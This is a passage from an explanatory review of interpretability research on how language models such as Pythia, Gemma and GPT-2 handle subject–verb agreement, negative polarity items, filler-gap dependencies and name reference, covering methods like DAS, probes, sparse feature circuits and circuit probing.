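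DAS appears to be far better still, but it has access to the model's output during training, and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had already found that a variant of DAS could control even an untrained model. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang had designed for probes. They kept the two classes of input but replaced the expected words with arbitrary ones. In the pronoun task, for example, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". These new words are unrelated to gender, so a method that makes a language model connect them with gender is creating the connection. A method's selectivity is its effect on the real words minus its effect on the arbitrary ones.

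The probe is more selective than DAS by this measure, at 4.24 against 3.34. Swapping along the probe's direction sometimes has a negative effect on the arbitrary words, and subtracting that effect can raise the probe's selectivity above its raw score. DAS, by contrast, also had a large effect on the arbitrary words.

An invented example shows how DAS can do this. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, (n, v). The first, n, is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one. The second, v, is always 0 in these sentences, but a later component would raise "give" above "dog" if v were positive and "dog" above "give" if v were negative. The base sentence is singular, with state (−1, 0), and the source sentence is plural, with state (1, 0).

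| Direction used | New state | Effect on "dog" and "give" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | none |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | "give" rises |

A probe would find the direction (1, 0), along which the two classes differ. DAS would find something like the mixed direction, which reads the difference in number from the first coordinate and writes it into the second, where the model itself never writes number. Training on "is" and "are" could produce a direction that works the same way, so part of the 10.74 score may come from routes that the model does not normally use.

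The reversal depends on model size. DAS was more selective than the probe in the three smallest models, though only by 0.01 in the third, and the probe was more selective in the other six. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, even the difference in means was more selective than DAS.

As with probes, subtracting the control score may be too harsh, because the model may still use the direction that DAS finds for "is" and "are". In a separate check, Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, trained DAS on sentences built from one set of words and tested it on sentences built from another. The results fluctuated considerably on the new words, which suggests that DAS had partly fitted the particular words in its training data. Swapping whole components, which involves no training, gave consistent results on both sets.

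### Two dependencies that Pythia learns in stages

Arora and colleagues could apply the same test to earlier versions of the 1-billion-parameter model because Pythia's developers released checkpoints saved during training. They chose two difficult tasks for this.

The first concerns negative polarity items, words such as "any" that need a suitable context, often a negation. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but if the sentence begins with "The" instead, it calls for "some". The second concerns filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "who" leaves an empty position later in the sentence. After "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", the sentence has to end, because "who" already fills the role of the missing name. If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs a word such as "him".

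In the fully trained model, the negation takes several steps to reach the prediction. Its effect moves from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones, from which the model predicts "any". The route developed in this order:

| Training step | Where swapping had an effect in the negation task |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | The first word, in all layers but the last, and the main verb |
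| 2,000 | Also "has", in the middle layers; the effect at the first word shrinks to the early layers |
| 3,000 | Also "that" |

The model took longer to learn the filler-gap task. At training step 2,000, the effect appeared at "who" or "that", at the following "the" and at the last word. It appeared at the main verb only after step 10,000. In both tasks, the model first moved the information fairly directly to the position where it makes the prediction, and later began routing it through intermediate positions. Arora and colleagues concluded that the mechanisms emerge in discrete stages.

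DAS found some effect even in the untrained model, so its scores alone cannot show when learning began. But the probe and DAS largely agreed on which regions mattered at each layer, which makes the changes in the route more credible. It is less certain that these changes were sudden, because the comparison uses a limited number of checkpoints. Kumon and Yanaka followed other filler-gap constructions through six checkpoints of the same model and found that the effects grew steadily, with the early layers ahead of the later ones. Embedded questions such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" came close to their final scores by step 4,000, while pseudo-clefts such as "Who the dancer is listening to is ..." were not yet close by step 10,000. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common in a standard English corpus, so the timing may depend on how often a construction appears in the training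 data. The two findings are compatible, because a route can begin to include a new region at a particular point in training while the effect strengthens gradually.

### What later circuit studies take from BLiMP

Researchers who search for circuits in GPT-type models also use BLiMP, but only parts of it suit them. BLiMP scores whole sentences, so its pairs can differ anywhere, while circuit studies usually score the next word after a prompt. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, kept only the six sets whose pairs differ in the last token alone. They give these examples:

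| Type of agreement | Prompt | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive, gender | Margaret is describing | herself | himself |
| Reflexive, number | Ruth wasn't discussing | herself | themselves |
| Determiner and noun | This woman sees these | eyes | eye |
| The same, irregular noun | Guy wouldn't argue about that | hypothesis | hypotheses |
| The same, with an adjective | Sara hasn't bored this displeased | senator | senators |
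| The same, irregular noun and adjective | Broccoli astounds this unemployed | child | children |

Only six of BLiMP's 67 sets pass this filter, and none tests whether a verb agrees with its subject. Four concern determiners such as "these", which come right before the predicted noun or are separated from it by one adjective. A circuit for these sets may therefore reveal little about how a model carries grammatical information past an attractor.

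Chen and colleagues could keep BLiMP's contrast between a right and a wrong word because their main method doesn't need a second prompt. They set connections to zero and check whether the remaining circuit still prefers the correct word. Methods that copy values from another run need a second prompt, which must meet stricter requirements.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains these demands for edge attribution patching, a common method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes. The two prompts must differ only in the relevant feature and match in surface form, length and tokenisation. If a singular noun were one token and its plural two, every later word would shift by one position, and comparing the two runs would mix the change in number with the change in position. Researchers who compare runs position by position therefore have to exclude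 such pairs or align them by region, as CausalGym does.

Zhang and colleagues include three agreement tasks among their twelve, all with two grammatical prompts:

- For the first, they use Marvin and Linzen's sentences, such as "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire". They score the result over about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verb forms, so it does not depend on one verb.
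- The second uses only sentences without a distracting noun, such as "The author" and "The authors", and compares "is" with "are".
- The third uses BLiMP's agreement sets with relative clauses. One prompt is "These students who loved the Borgias" and the other is "This student who loved the Borgias".

The third task changes two words because English determiners such as "this" also show number. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček ran interchange experiments on sentences such as "This short boy definitely admires the firefighter" and found that BERT used the number stored at "this" as well as at the subject. A circuit found with these pairs could include heads that read the determiner, which pairs beginning with "the" would not reveal.

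Kumon and Yanaka avoided the limits of BLiMP's existing pairs by extending the scripts that generated them. They built seven filler-gap constructions and eight contexts for negative polarity items, with several fillers and output words, so that a method could not succeed by detecting "who" alone. For comparison, they added a factual task about capitals, in which "Paris" or "Rome" determines whether the next word is "France" or "Italy". The related words are about as far apart as in the grammatical tasks, so any difference in mechanism is unlikely to come from distance alone.

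They also changed CausalGym's score. Whether "any" is grammatical after "No student" has little to do with how probable "some" is, so a comparison of the two words can mislead. Their version follows the probability of one word, y(b), across both prompts:

modified score = log [ p(y(b) | b) / p(y(b) | s) × p′(y(b) | s, b) / p′(y(b) | b, s) ]

The first fraction compares the probability of "any" in its proper context with its probability in the other context. The numerator of the second fraction is the probability of "any" when the intervention copies a value from its proper context into the other prompt, and the denominator is its probability when the intervention copies a value in the opposite direction. The score is high if the component carries whatever makes "any" acceptable.

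Not every standard benchmark includes grammar tests of this kind. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, has no task on subject–verb agreement, negative polarity items or filler-gap dependencies. Its only task in which sentence structure matters is indirect object identification, where the model must complete a passage such as "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to" with "Justin". The other tasks involve arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and facts about entities.

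### What the new format gains and loses

Converted pairs let researchers use the same procedure to test whether and where a model uses a property, for many kinds of grammar. Most earlier intervention studies built a dataset for one phenomenon, so their effects were hard to compare. CausalGym applies one score to 29 tasks, several methods and models of different sizes. It also divides sentences into regions, so researchers can follow a feature through them.

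The main thing lost in the conversion is the ungrammatical sentence. Targeted syntactic evaluation measures whether a model prefers "The keys to the cabinet are" to "The keys to the cabinet is". Researchers use converted pairs to find what makes the model switch from one acceptable continuation to another. A component could have a large effect on that switch without determining how the model scores a whole sentence. Kumon and Yanaka tested whether the components they had found for filler-gap dependencies also affect acceptability judgments. When they amplified those components, the model's accuracy on grammatical acceptability tests improved.

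Some phenomena do not fit the new format, which needs two grammatical prompts where changing one word makes a different next word correct. "What did Mary leave because John bought?" is ungrammatical because "what" is the object of "bought", and English does not allow a question word to move out of a clause that begins with "because". The problem lies in the structure of the whole sentence, and there is no obvious pair of prompts that would test it. CausalGym dropped centre embedding for a similar reason.

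Templates also produce sentences that people rarely write, such as "Broccoli astounds this unemployed child". Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that circuits found with one fixed template do not always carry over to paraphrases. They created five paraphrases of each prompt, but many of these are also built from templates, such as "The novel records that" followed by the original words. Kumon and Yanaka did find the same general pattern for filler-gap dependencies in naturally occurring sentences.

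Nearly all of these datasets are in English. Test sets exist for other languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Dutch and Russian, and MultiBLiMP has more than 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages, taken from annotated real text. But MultiBLiMP covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, and its pairs are of the original kind, in which the same sentence appears once with the right form and once with a wrong one.

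Converting them would take more than changing one noun, because in many languages articles and adjectives change with it. In 90 of its 101 languages, MultiBLiMP also has pairs in which the verb comes before the subject, so a GPT-type model would have to predict the noun from the verb. Some languages lack the clear contrast in outputs that the format requires. Jumelet and colleagues found that after a plural subject, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% of the time in Turkish, where plural marking on the verb is optional. Making a Turkish subject plural would therefore often not change the most likely verb form.

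## Tracing the circuit for subject–verb agreement

Researchers have taken the algorithm question further for subject–verb agreement than for any other part of grammar. The rule is simple to state, but any number of words can come between the subject and the verb, so a model cannot follow it by looking only at the last few words. In circuit studies, researchers try to identify the attention heads and neurons that carry out each step of the three-step account: representing the subject's number, carrying it to the verb position and raising the logit of the matching verb form.

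Researchers first looked for the circuit in recurrent networks. In 2019, a year after Giulianelli and colleagues corrected the number stored in an LSTM, Yair Lakretz and colleagues identified individual LSTM units that track number and syntactic structure. In 2021, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues published a causal analysis of transformers. They found evidence that specific neurons are involved in agreement, and their results depended on whether other words separated the subject from the verb.

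### A number signal in Gemma 2B

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) asked whether Google's language model Gemma 2B uses the same components for agreement in English and Spanish. Their English prompts came from CausalGym and had a relative clause after the subject. For Spanish, they built similar pairs of prompts from nouns and verbs generated by GPT-4. They chose Gemma partly because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens includes many non-English words as single tokens, which makes it easier to line up two prompts.

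They ran interchange interventions between singular and plural prompts and measured how much the difference between the two verbs' logits changed. In the early layers, swapping activations at the subject had a large effect. In layer 13, information about the subject's number reached the last token, mainly through one attention head, L13H7 (layer 13, head 7). A head in layer 17 had the next largest effect, and another head in that layer reduced the logit difference in favor of the correct verb.

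Ferrando and Costa-jussà used direct logit attribution to find out what happens after layer 13's attention. This method multiplies the vector that a component adds to the residual stream by the model's output matrix to estimate how much the component directly raises each word's logit. Most of the direct contribution came from the feed-forward layers after the head, especially the one in layer 13, where a single neuron (2069) dominated.

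Neurons in Gemma are the product of two terms:

neuron = g(x·w_gate) × (x·w_in)

Here x is the vector that the layer reads, w_gate and w_in are the neuron's input weights, and g is a nonlinear function. A neuron of this kind can take large values of either sign. Neuron 2069 promotes plural forms such as "are" and "were" when it is positive, and singular forms such as "is" and "has" when it is negative. The product of L13H7's output and w_in was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, so the head's output pushes the neuron towards the correct sign.

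The head seems to write the number along one direction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using any labels, to the head's outputs. The first direction separated singular from plural subjects in both languages. They then added the English direction d to the head's output on Spanish prompts, or subtracted it:

new output = output ± α·d

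Adding d made plural verbs more likely than singular ones after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse after plural subjects. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers chose α, the size of the push, because it worked on a separate set of examples, so the experiment shows that Spanish verbs respond to the English direction but not whether the model normally uses it to the same degree in both languages. The feed-forward layer in layer 17 also contributed notably more in Spanish.

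Two other models in the family gave similar results, with L22H6 as the main attention head in Gemma 7B and L19H3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the model's preference for the correct verb form after plural Spanish subjects but only weakened it after singular ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that other model families and less closely related languages might differ.

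The second most important head, in layer 17, attends mostly to the subject, while L13H7 attends broadly across the prompt. The swaps showed that information from the subject had reached the word "that" and the verb after it by the middle layers. L13H7 may therefore get some of its information about the subject's number from those words rather than directly from the subject.

### Circuits of learned features

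A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to read. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used units from sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector x from inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each direction vᵢ is called a feature, fᵢ(x) is its activation, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the total activation, so only a few features are active on any one token. In an invented example, the vector at "keys" might be 2.0 times a feature for plural nouns plus 0.7 times a feature for household objects, plus some error. Researchers assign these names themselves, based on the text on which each feature is active and the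 words whose probabilities it changes.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as the model's vectors have dimensions. Testing every feature with its own intervention would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. If m is the difference in log probability between two verb forms, the estimated effect of replacing a feature's activation a on "The teacher" with its value on "The teachers" is

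effect ≈ (a on "The teachers" − a on "The teacher") × gradient of m with respect to a

The gradient can change between the two values, so they summed it at ten points along the way, a method called integrated gradients. A feature entered the circuit if its estimated effect exceeded a threshold. They studied four constructions:

| Construction | Prompt | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
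| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

To evaluate a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

The empty circuit is the model with everything replaced by averages. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's full preference for the correct verb. Fewer than 100 units were enough to reproduce more than half of that preference, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to do the same. Some of those units were the autoencoders' error terms, which nobody can interpret, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The researchers also left layers 0 and 1 intact,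 because components there tend to handle specific words that might not recur in the test set.

Volunteers rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, the features most important for agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, while the corresponding neurons averaged 30.2. Marks and colleagues noticed that the raters, who were machine learning researchers, often labelled a feature by topic and overlooked its grammatical role, such as marking plural nouns.

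To study agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit had 86 units, few enough to label by hand. Early features detect the subject's number, which affects the verb by two routes. One set of features promotes matching verb forms in general. Another detects the beginning of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and helps move the number to the end of it. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so this description covers about a fifth of the model's preference.

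The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared over 85% of their features. Pythia-70M therefore seems to use the same mechanism for both constructions, though linguists analyse them differently. The overlap with the other two constructions was smaller, in line with Finlayson and colleagues' results. A likely reason is that in "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers", the noun that controls the verb is the last token, so the model does not have to move the noun's number from an earlier position.

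### Circuits of ordinary neurons

The comparison between 100 features and 1,500 neurons depended on what counted as a neuron. A feed-forward layer expands its input vector into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and compresses the result. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of the compressed output as their neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the numbers before compression, which are neurons in the usual sense. Applying the nonlinear function to each of these numbers separately favors separate roles for them, whereas the compressed coordinates are mixtures of them.

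On the same four constructions in Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The scoring method accounted for the remaining difference from autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP), which computes the gradient on a simplified copy of the model. The copy freezes nonlinear operations at their values for the given input, so attention weights, for example, are constants. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

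With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. The researchers ran these final tests on the original model rather than the simplified copy. Experiments with two Gemma 2 models also supported the conclusion that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

A smaller circuit is not necessarily easier to understand, and the volunteers' ratings of neurons applied to the compressed coordinates. But neurons have a practical advantage because they are part of the model. They leave no unexplained error term, and a researcher can study them at any point in training without first training an autoencoder for that version.

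### Eighteen neurons and one head in Pythia-1b

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete description of an agreement circuit so far. The final circuit is in Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 neurons. The researchers adapted the agreement templates from CausalGym to produce pairs of prompts that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors".

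They assembled the circuit partly by hand. Starting from the neurons that RelP scored highly, they added a few that had emerged from an earlier analysis with distributed alignment search (DAS). This gave 21 candidates. They removed three whose absence made little difference and kept the rest, together with one attention head:

| Where | Component | Mean activation, singular subject | Mean activation, plural subject | Role |
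|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, layers 1–12 | 10 neurons, such as neuron 5060 in layer 9 | −0.11 | 3.55 | Respond to plural nouns |
| From subject to last token | Head L13H7 | | | Carries the number |
| Last token, layer 14 | Neuron 1160 | −0.06 | 2.88 | Raises plural verbs |
| Last token, layer 14 | Neuron 4146 | 1.67 | −0.05 | Raises singular verbs |
| Last token, layer 14 | Neuron 6888 | 0.95 | −0.11 | Raises singular verbs |
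| Last token, layers 14–15 | 5 neurons | | | Oppose the correct verb |

This L13H7 has nothing to do with the head of the same name in Gemma 2B, beyond having a similar job.

The ten neurons at the subject barely activate on singular nouns or on words that are not nouns. In this part of the circuit, the model appears to mark plurals and treat the absence of a mark as singular. At the last token, it has separate neurons for each number. The five neurons that oppose agreement are active in the model, and ablating all of them increases its preference for the correct verb by 24.7%. Yao and colleagues kept these neurons in the circuit because they wanted to represent the model's mechanism, not build the best possible circuit.

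They evaluated the circuit with two measures based on the agreement gap, G, which is the average log ratio of the probability of the original prompt's correct verb form to that of the other form. In the unchanged model, G is 3.48 on the original prompts, which corresponds to the correct form being about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. On the paired prompts, where the other form is correct, G is −3.48.

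Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the researchers replace the circuit's values with averages:

necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

Sufficiency measures how far the gap moves towards that of the paired prompt when they replace the circuit's values with those from it:

sufficiency = (G − G after swap) / (G − G on paired prompt) = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

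After the ablation, the correct verb is still about twice as probable as the wrong one. After the swap, the originally wrong verb is about ten times as probable as the originally correct one. The rest of the model keeps running, so calling the 18 neurons and a head "sufficient" does not mean that they could produce agreement on their own. Marks and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues avoided that test because it is hard to decide what belongs outside a circuit, especially when testing a single component.

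As a benchmark, they intervened on L13H7 together with every neuron in layers 1–12 at the subject and layers 14–15 at the last token. This set has about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit, but necessity rose only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%. They also replaced the set's neurons outside the circuit with values from other, randomly chosen prompts. The gap stayed between 3.54 and 3.68, whether or not the other prompt's subject had the same grammatical number.

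Within L13H7, they used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the number. The head's output has 256 dimensions.

| Part of L13H7 changed | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67 | 68 |
| One direction | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5 | −3.3 |

DAS can exploit routes that the model does not normally use, but the last row makes that less likely here. If DAS had mixed the number direction with something else, some information about number would have remained in the other 255 dimensions, and ablating them would have weakened agreement. As in Gemma, one head appears to carry number along one direction, although Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction in Gemma by a different method.

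### Where the small circuit works and where it fails

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, then tested it on other constructions and on 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They wrote a partner for each WikiText sentence. For example, they paired "The origins of Imagism are" with "The origin of Imagism is".

| Prompts | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
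|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78 | 83 |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86 | 89 |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76 | 80 |
| The guard | 67 | 78 |
| WikiText sentences | 73 | 82 |

Sufficiency was 82% with subjects that had not appeared in the original prompts and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms. Values also transferred between constructions. A circuit state from a sentence with a relative clause could change the verb in a sentence with a prepositional phrase. Transfer from prompts like "The guard" to the longer constructions was weaker, with a sufficiency of 53% to 59%.

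The circuit failed most clearly on prompts with an added adverb, such as "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42%, and the original verb still scored slightly higher after the swap. The unchanged model handled these prompts well, with a gap of 3.70, so it must have used components outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last token may be specific to predictions that follow a noun phrase. That cannot fully explain the failure, because the circuit works on "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb.

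Other limits follow from choices the researchers made in advance. They left out layer 0's neurons at the subject because ablating them raised the model's prediction error sharply, by 0.82 nats (natural-log units), while ablating layer 5's neurons there had almost no effect. They took this as a sign that layer 0 might construct the grammatical number and the circuit only pass it on. But layer 0 may also supply other information about the word, in which case ablating it would do general damage. They also left out the preposition and a weaker head, L15H2, although both carry some of the number. They describe the circuit as a sparse representation of one route through the model, not its complete agreement mechanism.

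Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, illustrates how much the choice of units matters. He searched only the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. On singular subjects such as "Alice", a circuit of 12 heads reached 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for the whole model. On plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads reached only 53%, compared with 88% for the whole model. In the hardest setting, which combined plurals with negation, irregular verbs and other complications, the circuit needed 125 of the model's 144 heads to reach 80%. Africa warns that his greedy search could have missed heads that work only in combination, and he suggests that the feed-forward layers may handle part of the task.

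### A stable behaviour with a changing circuit

Yao and colleagues also used Pythia's saved checkpoints to follow the circuit from the beginning of training. They studied Pythia-1b and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m, each trained from a different random seed. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both.

Up to step 512 of 143,000, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right, because they preferred singular verbs after every subject. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1b was 99.0% accurate and the median for the ten smaller models was 96.9%. Accuracy then fell to 94.8% for Pythia-1b and a median of 91.7% for the others.

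The components behind this fairly stable behaviour changed much more. The table shows how many neurons at the subject were needed to reach at least 50% necessity and 50% sufficiency in Pythia-1b. It also gives the lower of the two measures for each of the three main heads.

| Training step | Neurons at the subject | L15H7 (%) | L15H2 (%) | L13H7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4 | 30.7 | 3.5 or less |
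| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

The neuron counts are estimates, because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. The small rise after step 18,000 may partly reflect that interpolation. Most of the neurons in the late circuits were already in the earlier, larger ones. For example, all 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000.

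To link the neurons to the heads, Yao and colleagues changed a neuron at the subject and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the change while holding one head's input from that position fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head. Early in training, the important neurons affected the verb mainly through L15H7. As L13H7 became stronger, many of the same neurons began to work through it instead.

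The smaller models followed the same general pattern. At step 2,000, they needed between 345 and 766 neurons. By the end of training, the eight models that trained normally needed between 6 and 58. The leading head changed in six of the ten models, and the new one was sometimes in an earlier layer and sometimes in a later one. The top three heads changed in all ten.

Training error rose suddenly in the other two models, and both then needed many more neurons. One kept its ability to produce agreement, and its circuit shrank again to 30 neurons, none of them among the 12 it had used at step 50,000. The other lost much of the ability and relearned it, but training ended before its circuit could shrink again. It finished with 255 neurons, only one of them from its earlier set of 35. A model can therefore return to the same behaviour with almost entirely different components.

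Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking circuit to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces that solution with a more general one. They hypothesise that the early circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one, but they leave the cause to future work.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Curt Tigges and colleagues, followed circuits in Pythia models for four tasks, including agreement. Yao and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the algorithm stayed the same, while the circuit's components and size could change. Tigges and colleagues studied whole heads and feed-forward layers, so they could not have seen changes among individual neurons.

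The two studies agree on the three steps. Both before and after the change of heads, Pythia-1b represents number at the subject, moves it with attention and reads it out with neurons. But the route changed. The layer 15 heads used earlier in training took the number almost entirely from the subject. By the end of training, L13H7 also took it from the preposition, with an effect about half as large as that from the subject. Some of the number information now passed through an intermediate position, much as CausalGym's experiments on the same model had found for negation and "any". Whether this counts as a new algorithm depends on whether the algorithm's description includes the positions that the information passes through.

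### A search that found no circuit

*Sparse Feature Circuits* and the studies that followed it score components by their effect on the verb. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, start from a hypothesis about an internal variable, such as the subject's number, and look for the part of a model that computes it:

1. They freeze the model and choose one attention or feed-forward block.
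2. They train a mask that switches parts of the block on or off, so that its remaining outputs are similar for subjects with the same number and different for subjects with different numbers. A penalty keeps the selected part small.
3. They check whether the outputs of the selected part can be used to classify new examples.
4. They ablate the selected part and test the model's behaviour. As a control, they ablate random parts of the same size.

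Circuit probing was first tested on small networks with known tasks. One network learned to compute a² + b modulo 113, a task that does not require b². Linear probes still recovered b² perfectly, because a representation that identifies b also determines b². Circuit probing scored 54.9% on b², close to the 50% expected from recognising the numbers alone. Erasing b² with amnesic probing also removed information about b, so the network's accuracy fell, wrongly suggesting that it used b².

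In GPT-2 Small, the method found a part of layer 6's attention block that carries the subject's number to the verb. Ablating it substantially reduced accuracy on sentences with one or two attractors, while ablating random parts did not. In GPT-2 Medium, the same search found no part of any block whose removal substantially damaged subject–verb agreement. Ablating parts of the attention blocks in layers 7 and 18 reduced accuracy only slightly. The method did find a circuit in GPT-2 Medium for the number of reflexive pronouns such as "themselves".

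Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks in GPT-2 Medium may compute the subject's number independently, so that the others compensate when one is missing. They would not have detected this because they tested one block at a time. In some of the Pythia-410m models that Yao and colleagues studied, one head scored over 80% at the end of training, while in others the best head scored only about a third. Different training runs can evidently spread the same job over more or fewer components, so a search for one dominant component may succeed in one model and fail in another of similar design.

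### Which noun is the subject?

The final step of the three-step account is the best explained. In both Gemma 2B and Pythia-1b, researchers have identified neurons that respond to the grammatical number information reaching the last token, and have shown which verb forms these neurons promote. Pythia's behaviour with adverbs indicates that the list of neurons is incomplete. For the middle step, researchers have identified attention heads and directions that carry the number information, though the heads differ between models and even between stages of training, and some of the information passes through intermediate words.

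The first step combines two easily confused operations, one of which is working out whether a noun is plural. Lepori and colleagues located this operation in the earliest feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. They trained the mask on the number of the attractor, then ablated the part they had found. Agreement with the subject fell almost to chance, so the model must use the same components to extract number from both nouns. The location is fairly clear, but how these components recognise a plural is still unknown.

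The other operation is choosing the subject from among the nouns. If the model extracts number from both "keys" and "cabinet", something must make the later heads pass on the number of "keys" rather than that of "cabinet". The studies of Gemma, Llama and Pythia do not explain this, because their prompt pairs change the subject's number but not its position. The researchers already know where the subject is and intervene there. RelP is also poorly suited to the question because it treats attention weights as constants, and so leaves out a neuron's effect on which word a head attends to.

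Evidence from Yao and colleagues counts against the simplest answer, that the model copies the first noun. They tested prompts such as "At the office, the guards near the doctor", in which a singular noun comes before the subject. On average, Pythia-1b preferred the correct verb even more strongly than on the original prompts, with a gap of 4.33, and the circuit's sufficiency was 85%. The model might still use a rule such as "take the first noun that does not follow a preposition", which would work on all of these prompts without a full syntactic analysis.

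Marks and colleagues' features for the beginnings of clauses and phrases are the best clue to how a GPT-type model chooses the noun that the verb agrees with, but the circuit containing them has a faithfulness of 0.21. Ravfogel and colleagues provided more direct evidence in BERT. They changed whether the model treated the verb as inside a relative clause, and this changed which noun the verb agreed with. Researchers could study the choice of noun in a GPT-type model by comparing "The keys to the cabinet" with "Beside the keys the cabinet". Both prompts contain the plural "keys" and end with the singular "cabinet", but the first calls for "are" and the second for "is".

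A full account would also have to explain the model's mistakes. At the end of training, Pythia-1b still fails on about 5% of the pairs, and its errors occur when the second noun, the attractor, differs in number from the subject. The 18-neuron circuit describes how the subject's number reaches the verb, but it does not predict which of these pairs the model will get wrong.

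## Tracing circuits for reference and for long-distance dependencies

The agreement circuits explain how a noun's number reaches the verb, but not how the model picks the right noun. Circuit studies of reference examine that choice directly, because the model has to work out which person is named next or which people a pronoun refers to. Filler-gap dependencies are harder still, since the model must keep track of a phrase until it reaches the gap, where nothing is pronounced.

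### Choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives the drink). They made the prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and items. Across 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model, so success depends on the prompts or the scoring.

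Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that carry out these steps, and sorted them into seven types:

| Type of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals that the name is a repeat |
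| Previous token | Word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" to that word |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and also signals the repeat |
| S-inhibition | Last token, "to" | Reads the signal and turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last token | Attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | Last token | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
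| Backup name mover | Last token | Copies the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

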